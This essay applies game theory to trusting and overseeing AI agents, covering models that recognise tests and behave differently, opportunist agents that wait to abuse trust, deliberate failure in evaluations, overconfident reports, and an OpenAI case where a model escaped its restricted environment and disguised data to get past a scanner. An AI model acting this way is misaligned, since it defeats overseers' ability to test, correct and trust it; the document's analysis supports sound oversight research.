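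The lenient rule works only if she can commit to it. A system that behaved well in 70% of the tests would fail, but she would still gain 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 by deploying it. If she deployed such systems anyway, opportunists would have no reason to aim for 80%. Without commitment, they behave well only half the time in equilibrium, so she gains nothing from deploying them and is back at 0.5.

Even that is more than she could get if the system remembered its tests. She could choose the number of tests at random to keep the system uncertain about whether a task is real, and with commitment this works as well as imperfect recall. Without commitment, Selten's backward induction applies again, because an opportunist that has been through the largest possible number of tests knows that the next task is real. Chen and colleagues prove that she can then do no better than decide from her initial belief,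 which gives her a payoff of 0 in this example.

Imperfect recall can work even if a system has some clues about whether it is being tested. With enough tests, the trustor can still catch nearly all opportunists if every clue a system might see in deployment also appears in tests with some minimum probability. She must also be able to simulate the task and judge the result, which may be hardest for the long, complex jobs that would make a system most valuable. Chen and colleagues add that an opportunist might behave worse if it expected a successor with similar objectives to replace it after a failed test.

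### Committing to act on the result

Commitment matters even when a test is perfectly accurate. Suppose a company builds an AI system for the trustor, with the payoffs of the single-round trust game. If she accepts the system and it is honest, she and the company get 20 each. If she accepts it and it is treacherous, the company gets 40 and she gets nothing. If she refuses it, they get 10 each. Before she decides, she can find out whether the system is honest at a cost of 2.

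If she commits to always evaluating the system and rejecting a treacherous one, the company does better by building an honest one, and her payoff is 20 − 2 = 18. Without commitment, she would be tempted to save the 2 by skipping the evaluation, and both sides randomise as in the inspection game. She then evaluates the system only two times in three, the company builds a treacherous system a fifth of the time, and her expected payoff falls to 16.

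To get 18, she only has to commit to giving up a gain of 2, for example by paying an evaluator in advance and showing the company the receipt. If she could not evaluate the system, the company would have to commit to giving up a gain of 20. Evaluation is most useful in this case because it allows a weak commitment to replace a strong one. A company that expects her to skip the test, or to deploy the system whatever the result, has no reason to make the system honest.

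### How well current models recognise tests

The evaluation game does not settle how well real systems can recognise that they are being observed. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the written reasoning of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, in a test whose instructions stated that a high biology score would prevent the model's deployment. The model first planned to give some wrong answers, then considered that this might be a test of ethics and submitted correct ones.

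In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured recognition more systematically. They gave 12 language models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked whether each was a test. They report the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would yield 0.5. The probability ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

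These figures depend on the method. A set of questions that worked well for one model could lower another's result by up to 0.08. Which model wrote the answers in a real transcript also explained 11% of the variation in scores. Every judging model rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use.

Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the question doesn't distort the comparison and that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The benchmark doesn't measure whether a model acts on what it recognises.

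A trustor also cannot tell from an average of 0.76 or 0.89 which row of the table above applies. In the game, the opportunist passes every test if it can identify even one real task in a thousand with certainty. A model could be able to do this despite a modest average, or might be unable to despite a high one. For this purpose, a benchmark would have to measure how many real tasks a model can identify without ever mistaking a test for one.

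Other studies measure how often models mention being tested without being asked about it. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals). Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% as it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5. These numbers probably understate recognition, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

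Evidence also suggests that recognising a test affects behaviour. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on models they had trained to avoid covert actions. The models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in an evaluation, and this awareness made covert actions less likely. Part of the apparent improvement from training may therefore have come from the models becoming better at recognising tests. Li and colleagues also cite studies in which altering the internal activity associated with recognising tests changed safety-relevant behaviour.

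The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts and concludes that frontier models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. The experts disagreed about whether staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave provide meaningful evidence.

### Public and private choices

An experimenter can also tell a model that its choices will be observed and see whether its behaviour changes. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models, each playing single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against strangers. In half of the 1,000 main trials, the prompt stated that the choice would go on a record that future opponents could see, with +1 for cooperation and −1 for defection. In the other half, it stated that the choice was anonymous.

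The three reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often in public. For the two ordinary instruction-tuned models, the difference was 3.9 points.

This resembles control, but the future opponents existed only in the prompt. Each trial ended after one round, and nothing the model did affected a later one. The public notice also put a plus sign next to cooperation, which might have encouraged a model to cooperate even if it ignored later opponents.

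The models reacted much more strongly to the opponent's reputation. The reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with opponents who had a high public score than with those who had a low one, and for the instruction-tuned models the difference was 37 percentage points. A player who cares only about points should ignore that score, because defection earns more points in a single round whatever the opponent does. But people do reward strangers for a good record, and the models may have reproduced that norm.

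Jung and colleagues also had the models play 30-round games against scripted opponents. Some of Qwen3-8B's reasoning suggests learning without control. The model estimated from the record how often its opponent cooperated, then chose the best reply for one round, as if its choice could not affect what the opponent did next. A one-sentence reminder that the best move in a single round might not produce the highest total increased the gap between the model's cooperation rates with generous and exploitative opponents from 53 to 80 percentage points, although the payoffs and rules were the same.

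### Consumers who keep buying from dishonest sellers

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had language models play a game in which their choices did affect later rounds. Copies of GPT-5.1 played four sellers and four consumers over 16 rounds. Each consumer had a large or a small problem, and only the sellers knew which, as with a car repair. A thorough treatment cost the seller 6 and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only the small problem. A consumer whose problem was solved got 10 minus the seller's price, and one who stayed out of the market got 1.6.

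In the basic version, a seller could provide the cheap treatment and charge for the thorough one. A consumer whose problem was not solved could tell from the payoff that something had gone wrong. In some markets, consumers could recognise each seller from round to round and avoid one who had cheated them. In others, the sellers' labels changed, so consumers could not tell who had cheated them.

When prompted to maximise their own payoff, sellers planned to under-treat nearly every large problem, whether or not consumers could recognise the seller. Prices fell, and from the fourth round almost all consumers bought. Where they could recognise sellers, the four consumers together earned 55 over the 16 rounds, compared with 160 where they couldn't. They would have earned 102 if they had all stayed out of the market. Consumers looked mainly at prices and kept buying at a loss.

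Sellers who lose few customers by cheating have little reason to stop, so their behaviour doesn't show that they would ignore a real threat. Standard theory also predicts constant cheating here, because everyone knew which round was the last. The consumers' behaviour is harder to defend, since those who could recognise sellers would have earned more by staying out of the market.

The results changed when the prompt gave sellers no objective. Consumers then earned more when they could recognise sellers (184 against 103), and sellers were slightly more honest. Instructing sellers in the prompt to care only about fairness, or only about the total payoff, nearly eliminated under-treatment. These one-sentence instructions had a much larger effect than the opportunity to build a reputation.

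### Concern for the future or a reaction to words

A sceptic can explain many of these findings without assuming that a model considers the future. Language models learn from human text, in which people often behave better when others are watching, so a prompt that mentions a public record may make cooperative text more likely. Small changes in wording can also shift a model's answers for no strategic reason. Erlei and Meub told their models to pretend to be participants and stay in character, which encourages imitation.

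If a system behaves differently when it appears to be under observation, a trustor can't assume that its test record predicts its behaviour on unobserved tasks. This limit on learning holds largely regardless of which explanation is right, but the explanation matters a great deal for control. A system that reacts only to the word "recorded" would behave well after an announcement with no check behind it, but could ignore a real check that nobody mentioned, and larger penalties would not improve its behaviour.

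An experimenter could separate the two by varying the stakes while keeping the wording almost constant. In the open-ended trust game, an opportunist should honour trust when the chance of another round is 0.9 and abuse it when the chance is 0.5. If a model behaves the same way at both values but changes when someone paraphrases the instructions, it is probably reacting to the wording.

A more revealing test would make the two explanations predict opposite behaviour. For example, the choice could be public, with rules stating that later partners will exploit anyone with a cooperative record. A model that follows the usual association between observation and good behaviour should still cooperate more in public, whereas one that takes its future payoff into account should cooperate less. In another version, the record could be visible only to people who will never deal with the model, so observation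 would give it no strategic reason to change its behaviour.

The games should be unfamiliar, because a model may have read about standard games and their solutions. Even in unfamiliar games, a model that accurately imitates far-sighted people would pass these tests. A trustor could still rely on the model's response to incentives, as long as the imitation stayed accurate at the stakes she cares about.

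The tests could also miss strategic behaviour that arises through selection, as in the digital organisms. A system shaped this way might ignore stakes described in a prompt, yet behave well only under the conditions in which its developers checked it during training. To detect this, experimenters would have to train otherwise identical systems under different checks and compare what they do when nobody is checking.

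## Proposals to let AI agents earn autonomy

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running code, sending messages or paying for services. Its user must decide what it may do without approval. If every action needs approval, the agent saves little work, but if none does, it could make a serious mistake before anyone notices. An obvious compromise is to oversee the agent closely at first and relax the oversight as its record grows.

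Employers do much the same with new staff. But the agent's record comes from a period of close oversight, and the trustor wants to use it to predict how the agent will behave when she watches less.

### Authority that depends on reputation

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, works out such a compromise in detail for markets in which AI agents work for people and for each other. An agent's reputation is a public, verifiable history of its past tasks. Each trustor decides how good a reputation she requires, so an agent with a good reputation may still not qualify for a particularly risky task. The main rules are as follows.

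| Situation | What happens to the agent's authority |
|---|---|
| The agent has a low reputation | It works under strict limits, such as a cap on the value of each transaction, and someone must oversee it |
| The agent has a high reputation | It works with minimal intervention |
| The task is routine and easy to undo | The agent can hold a standing permission if its reputation is above the threshold |
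| The task is high-stakes, for example in healthcare | The agent gets access for that task only, where appropriate after a person has approved it |
| The agent's reputation drops suddenly, or it behaves suspiciously | It loses its active permissions at once, and so do agents further down the chain |

Agents therefore gain authority gradually and can lose it immediately. The trust game supports this asymmetry, because abusing trust once proves that a trustee is an opportunist, while honouring it once may prove nothing. Outside the game, a bad score can also come from bad luck or from a competitor's false complaints, which Tomašev and colleagues list among the threats to such a market.

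Reputation has two purposes in this scheme. It predicts how reliable an agent will be (learning), and it gives agents a reason to behave well, because a damaged reputation would reduce their future earnings (control). These purposes can conflict. If the trustor takes good behaviour as proof of a trustworthy type and stops checking, she removes the threat that may have produced that behaviour.

Agents can also inflate their reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing a single score with signed credentials for particular skills, and also rating how clearly an agent explains its work and whether it follows safety rules. Such credentials help a trustor judge ability, since a record of translating contracts is better evidence for the next contract than a high general score. They help less against an agent that does good work until it finds something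 worth taking, because that agent's credentials would be genuine. Tomašev and colleagues also list the threat of an agent that completes its task well but hides a weakness in the result for later use. A trustor who missed the weakness would record another success.

### What a record shows about ability and motive

An agent can't solve a hard problem by deciding to look competent, so its successes are good evidence of ability whatever its motives. If an agent made mistakes in 1% of tasks, independently of each other, it would have only a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without one. A trustor who has checked 300 similar tasks and found no mistakes can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. (Failures are weaker evidence, because an agent can fail on purpose. Tomašev and colleagues cite studies in which language models did so in evaluations.)

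The same 300 tasks are much weaker evidence of motives, because an opportunistic agent may be waiting for a larger gain or for a task that nobody will check.

A trustor often sees only that a task went wrong and can't tell whether the agent was incompetent or dishonest. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who must judge both the agent's competence and its honesty. She can do each task herself or pay less for an agent that might fail. The agent privately knows its chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. An honest agent reports truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most fees over time. The user finds out how well the agent does only if she gives it the task.

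Here is an example with invented numbers. Agents succeed at easy tasks nine times in ten and at hard tasks two times in ten. For an able agent 80% of tasks are easy, and for a less able one 40%. The user starts with a 50% belief that the agent is able and, independently, a 50% belief that it is honest. Strategic agents always report high confidence. Her beliefs then change like this:

| What she sees | Belief that the agent is able | Belief that it is honest |
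|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| High confidence, then success | 64% | 47% |
| High confidence, then failure | 36% | 14% |

A success improves her opinion of the agent's ability but slightly lowers her opinion of its honesty. An honest agent reports high confidence and then succeeds in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of tasks. A strategic agent does so in 62%, because it also claims high confidence on hard tasks and sometimes succeeds at them. The probability she assigns to the agent being honest therefore falls to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.62), or about 47%.

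Arghal and colleagues prove that their two-period game has no equilibrium in which every agent reports truthfully. If the user believed all reports, she would attribute each failure to bad luck, and a strategic agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation. In some cases a strategic agent may instead report low confidence when it expects to succeed. In general, an agent that gets itself rejected produces no evidence about its performance.

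They also gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. They calculated that its way of reporting lost 68% of the gains that delegation could have brought. A more sophisticated user could recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports lacked the information needed to recover the rest. This matters for graduated autonomy because a trustor who relaxes her oversight often relies on the agent to say when it needs help, and a record of completed tasks is weak evidence that it will.

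### A new role with fewer checks and larger temptations

Even a sound conclusion about one role may not carry over to the next. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 1% of the actions it proposes, and a reviewer stops nine out of ten of these errors. Only one error per thousand proposed actions then gets through. If the trustor dismisses the reviewer because of this record, errors become ten times as common. She can avoid this mistake by keeping a record of what the agent proposed before the review.

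That remedy works for mistakes an agent makes because it lacks ability. But an opportunistic agent that expects the reviewer to stop any abuse has no reason to propose one, so its proposals will look as harmless as a trustworthy agent's.

A higher limit also raises the cost of an error. If the agent may spend up to 100 dollars per transaction and wastes the full amount 1% of the time, its errors cost the user an average of one dollar per transaction. If she raises the limit to 10,000 dollars because the agent has done well, the same error rate costs her an average of 100 dollars per transaction.

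The prospect of a higher limit also gives an opportunist a reason to wait. Say that it can abuse trust only once, for the full amount, and needs 600 clean transactions before its limit rises from 100 to 10,000 dollars. If *w* is the chance that it will still be in use for each next transaction, and we ignore what it earns honestly in the meantime, waiting is better when

*w*^600 × 10,000 > 100,

which holds if *w* is above about 0.992. Six hundred transactions might take a person months, but a fast AI agent could finish them in an afternoon. Its user is unlikely to replace it in that time, so *w* would be very close to 1. In the experiment by Kartal and colleagues, an opportunist would not wait for the highest level of trust, because later rounds were worth much less to him. A probation that a trustor measures in tasks may not impose a comparable delay on an AI agent.

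### Replaceable identities and financial penalties

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses this temptation in markets where an agent can abandon its identity and return under a new one. Its main example is commerce between AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers where anyone can open an account without proving who they are. An agent with better ratings and a longer track record attracts more business. In each round, it can serve its clients for a fee, or take a share of what they have entrusted to it and start again.

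In the paper's baseline figures, the fee is 6% of the business an agent handles, and a dishonest agent can take 70%. The largest possible amount of business is 1. A new identity costs 0.05 and starts with business of only 0.01. Suppose that reputation changes so slowly that an honest agent expects its business to stay at its current level, *v*, and that its discount factor is 0.9. Its future fees are then worth

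0.06*v*/(1 − 0.9) = 0.6*v*.

If it steals instead, it gets 0.7*v* at once, pays 0.05 for the new identity and can expect to earn about 0.005 in fees under it. Stealing pays if

0.7*v* − 0.045 > 0.6*v*,

or when *v* is above about 0.45. The agent is honest while its business is small and steals once its reputation has brought in enough. The cost of a new identity stays fixed while the temptation grows, so it deters small agents but not large ones.

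A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.95, never gains by stealing because its future fees are worth 1.2*v*, and a better reputation makes it more reluctant to steal. Whether a better reputation makes an agent less or more likely to steal therefore depends on how its future fees compare with what it could take today.

An agent that could keep its identity after a theft might lose little business. Suppose its rating and the maturity of its record both stand at 0.9, and each new round counts for a tenth. A theft would then reduce its business only from 0.9 to about 0.86, while a forced restart would reduce it to 0.01. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for a given value of future business, an agent has more reason to steal if it keeps more of its reputation afterwards. But a forced restart is a weak threat if new identities are cheap and attract clients quickly. In the example with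 a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that could get a new identity for free would steal at any level of business.

A financial penalty can provide the missing deterrent. The market could require each agent to deposit a stake proportional to its business, and confiscate the stake if the agent steals. With a stake of 10%, a theft in the example is worth only 0.6*v*. If locking up the money costs the agent 3% of the stake per round, its honest income is worth 0.57*v*. Stealing would then pay only if *v* were above 1.5, which exceeds its maximum, so the stake deters every agent.

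The deposit also makes each unit of business less profitable, so an agent has less reason to work for the ratings that attract more business. Gatta and colleagues show that a larger deposit never increases the effort of an agent that always stays honest, and can reduce it. The deposit should therefore be no larger than deterrence requires. Effort may also decline as an agent's ratings improve, because the agent has less to gain from improving them further.

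For AI agents, it also matters who loses the money. If a company posts the stake, it has a reason to choose, train and supervise its agent carefully. The agent has no reason to change what it does unless its training or instructions make it respond to the company's losses.

### Restriction, retraining and blocking

A buyer can influence a human seller mainly by promising or withholding future business. People who develop and use AI systems have more options, and these affect the value of the record in different ways.

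Overseers can exert control by threatening to restrict what the system is allowed to do, but this works only if the system values what it would lose. A company that earns money from an agent clearly does. A language model may not, since it may respond to words about consequences without weighing the consequences themselves. The threat also has limited force against a system that wants access in order to commit one large abuse. Such a system will behave well until the opportunity comes, and afterwards it will no longer need the access.

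Retraining changes the system itself. It can turn an opportunist into a trustworthy type, which no threat in the trust game can do. It can also have unintended effects, for example if the system learns to avoid only those abuses that its developers noticed. Either way, the old record describes a system that no longer exists. Suppose a trustor was 95% confident in a system before its latest update. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the update changed its type, in which case she would give it a 50% chance of being trustworthy. Her confidence should fall to

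0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 86%.

A model may keep its name and ratings after an update, so the trustor may not notice the change, just as customers may not notice that a restaurant has a new owner. New tests can restore the trustor's confidence, but that confidence is then based on the tests rather than the old record.

Developers can also block some actions, for example with a spending limit, a closed-off computing environment or a required signature. A limit of 100 dollars caps the loss from a single transaction whether the agent is trustworthy, opportunistic or confused. It works even if the trustor knows nothing about the agent's type and the agent doesn't care about the future. But a block doesn't protect against other harmful actions, and a capable system may find a way around it. The trustor also can't see what the agent would have done without the block unless someone records its attempts.

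A single measure can combine these methods. A person who must approve each payment blocks the bad ones and may report them to a developer, who then retrains the agent. The approval requirement also has a control effect if the agent expects to lose its access after a rejected payment. The trustor should be most careful about relaxing the requirement when she doesn't know which of these effects kept the agent's record clean.

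### Lighter oversight for systems that people can correct

A strong argument for early autonomy is that the trustor doesn't have to be right about the agent's type. If she can stop, restrict or retrain an agent soon after it misbehaves, she loses little by trusting it wrongly. She may lose more by reviewing thousands of harmless actions until she is certain.

Suppose that reviewing a finished task costs 2, and that a misbehaving agent would cause a loss of 50 per task until she stopped it. She puts the chance of having such an agent at 5%. If she reviews a random tenth of its tasks and a review always reveals misbehaviour, she will stop it after ten tasks on average. Her expected loss is

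0.05 × 10 × 50 = 25.

Over 1,000 tasks, she saves 900 reviews, worth 1,800. Lighter oversight is the better choice, even though she is still unsure of the agent's type.

The calculation depends on how well she can detect misbehaviour. If the agent hides it so well that a review finds it only one time in a hundred, her expected loss over 1,000 tasks rises to about 1,580 under lighter oversight, compared with about 250 if she reviews every task. Lighter oversight then adds about 1,330 to her expected losses and saves 1,800. That is still worthwhile, but it would not be if she put the chance of a misbehaving agent at 7% instead of 5%.

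Correction also comes too late for irreversible harm. An opportunist that needs only one abuse, such as leaking a secret, has achieved its aim before anyone reviews the task. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this and want agents to ask for confirmation before any irreversible action. If a critical, irreversible task fails, they would stop it immediately or call in a person.

More review doesn't always improve detection. According to the lay summary of *The Oversight Game*, people stop giving useful responses if an AI system asks them for help too often. Tomašev and colleagues similarly warn that overseers may start to approve requests by habit if they receive too many. They propose letting routine tasks run smoothly and requiring a written justification or manual intervention when the uncertainty is high. But overseers who no longer do routine work can lose the skill to recognise a bad result,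 so Tomašev and colleagues also suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an agent could have done.

### An agent that chooses when to ask

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) examine what would lead an AI agent to give a human the chance to correct its actions in advance. In each situation, an already trained AI system proposes an action. The AI chooses whether to go ahead or ask, and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The human can change or stop the action only if the AI asks and she has chosen to oversee. Otherwise the action goes ahead. Overman and Bayati deliberately leave out any way to override an AI that doesn't ask, to isolate its incentive to defer.

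They prove that if the AI gains by going ahead in some situation instead of asking, the human doesn't lose by it. The guarantee requires two assumptions:

- There is a common measure of how well things are going. Whenever one player changes its behaviour and the other does not, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as the common measure.
- Apart from her share in the common measure, the human doesn't benefit from being asked.

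If the AI gains by going ahead, the common measure must rise by the same amount. The human's payoff changes by that amount plus the effect on her of no longer being asked, which is not negative under the second assumption. So she can't end up worse off.

The theorem assumes that the incentives are already aligned. It gives a trustor no reason to believe this, and a good record would not prove it. The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the AI and the human identical payoffs, but an opportunist by definition has different ones. Overman and Bayati treat the assumptions as instructions for a designer, and they are mainly concerned with people who rely too much on a cooperative system. The result is useful for that purpose but of little use for dealing with an agent that has hidden motives.

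Small differences between the players' payoffs can also matter. If each player's payoff per step can differ from a shared payoff by up to κ, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the AI goes ahead, where γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 40. In the paper's simplest experiment, a single unsafe action carries a penalty of 50.

That experiment takes place on a simulated grid, where the experimenters put lava on an efficient route the AI has already learned. Asking and overseeing each carry a penalty of 0.1, so if oversight always prevents an unsafe action, it is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.2/50 = 0.4%. The simulated human doesn't know the way and can only pick a random safe move. As the two players learned by trial and error, unsafe actions fell from about 15% to zero, and the players' rate of intervention fell from about 50% to 28%.

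Identical payoffs don't guarantee this outcome. An AI that never asks and a human who always trusts are in equilibrium, however dangerous the proposed actions are, because the human would only waste effort by overseeing an AI that never asks, and the AI would gain nothing by asking a human who never oversees. Overman and Bayati prove that if the players can avoid unsafe actions at all, they can do so with the least possible oversight, and neither can then reduce it alone without losing safety. Their players found a safe solution in training, but the theorem doesn't ensure that others will.

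Overman and Bayati also trained two language models to play the game in 144 scenarios with tools such as email and payment services. In one scenario, the AI gives guests access to a smart lock although the user hasn't made clear which guests should have it or for how long. The models learned to ask and oversee mainly at such risky points. But a language model played the human, so the experiment doesn't show how a tired or distracted person would respond.

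### Restoring access to a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real decision about an agent's autonomy. OpenAI had built a model to work by itself for very long periods, and allowed limited, monitored use of it inside the company. During that use, the model behaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. It often looked for a way around restrictions in its computing environment, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user.

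In one case, the model had instructions to share a result only inside the company. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment and then published the result. In another, it disguised information to get past an automated scanner and wrote in its reasoning that this was the purpose. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so safeguards that checked one action at a time could miss the overall aim.

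Earlier models had also failed to publish their results in the same task, but according to OpenAI they were less persistent and gave up without finding a weakness. Their clean record was therefore partly due to their limited ability. A trustor who concluded from it that the models would continue to respect restrictions would have been wrong about a more capable successor, and possibly about the earlier models too.

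OpenAI paused access, then used retraining and blocking. It had noticed that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them better. That addresses an error of ability, but forgetfulness can't explain a deliberate attempt to get past a scanner. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests and built a monitor that checks the whole session for signs that the model is evading a restriction, and can pause the work until the user has looked at it. Nothing in the account indicates that the model had any reason to care about losing access, so there is no basis for treating the pause as a threat that improved its behaviour.

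Before restoring limited access, OpenAI recreated a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI doesn't report how many situations it recreated or what share of the actions the safeguards caught. The model also did not necessarily attempt the same actions again, because its behaviour varies and the reconstructions were imperfect.

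This replay is mainly evidence about the monitor. OpenAI restored access because it could better catch misbehaviour, without requiring a long clean record from the model. That is a reasonable basis for limited use, since a working monitor reduces the harm whatever the model's motives, but it would be a poor reason to remove the monitor later.

OpenAI reports that it saw no serious circumvention in the first weeks after it restored access. The retraining may have worked, the monitor may have stopped problems early, or serious attempts may have been rare or gone unnoticed. The company has since adjusted the safeguards to interrupt users less often, and says this did not weaken them. It could test that claim by adding known violations to recorded sessions and counting how many the monitor still catches. This would measure detection directly, even in weeks when the model did nothing wrong.
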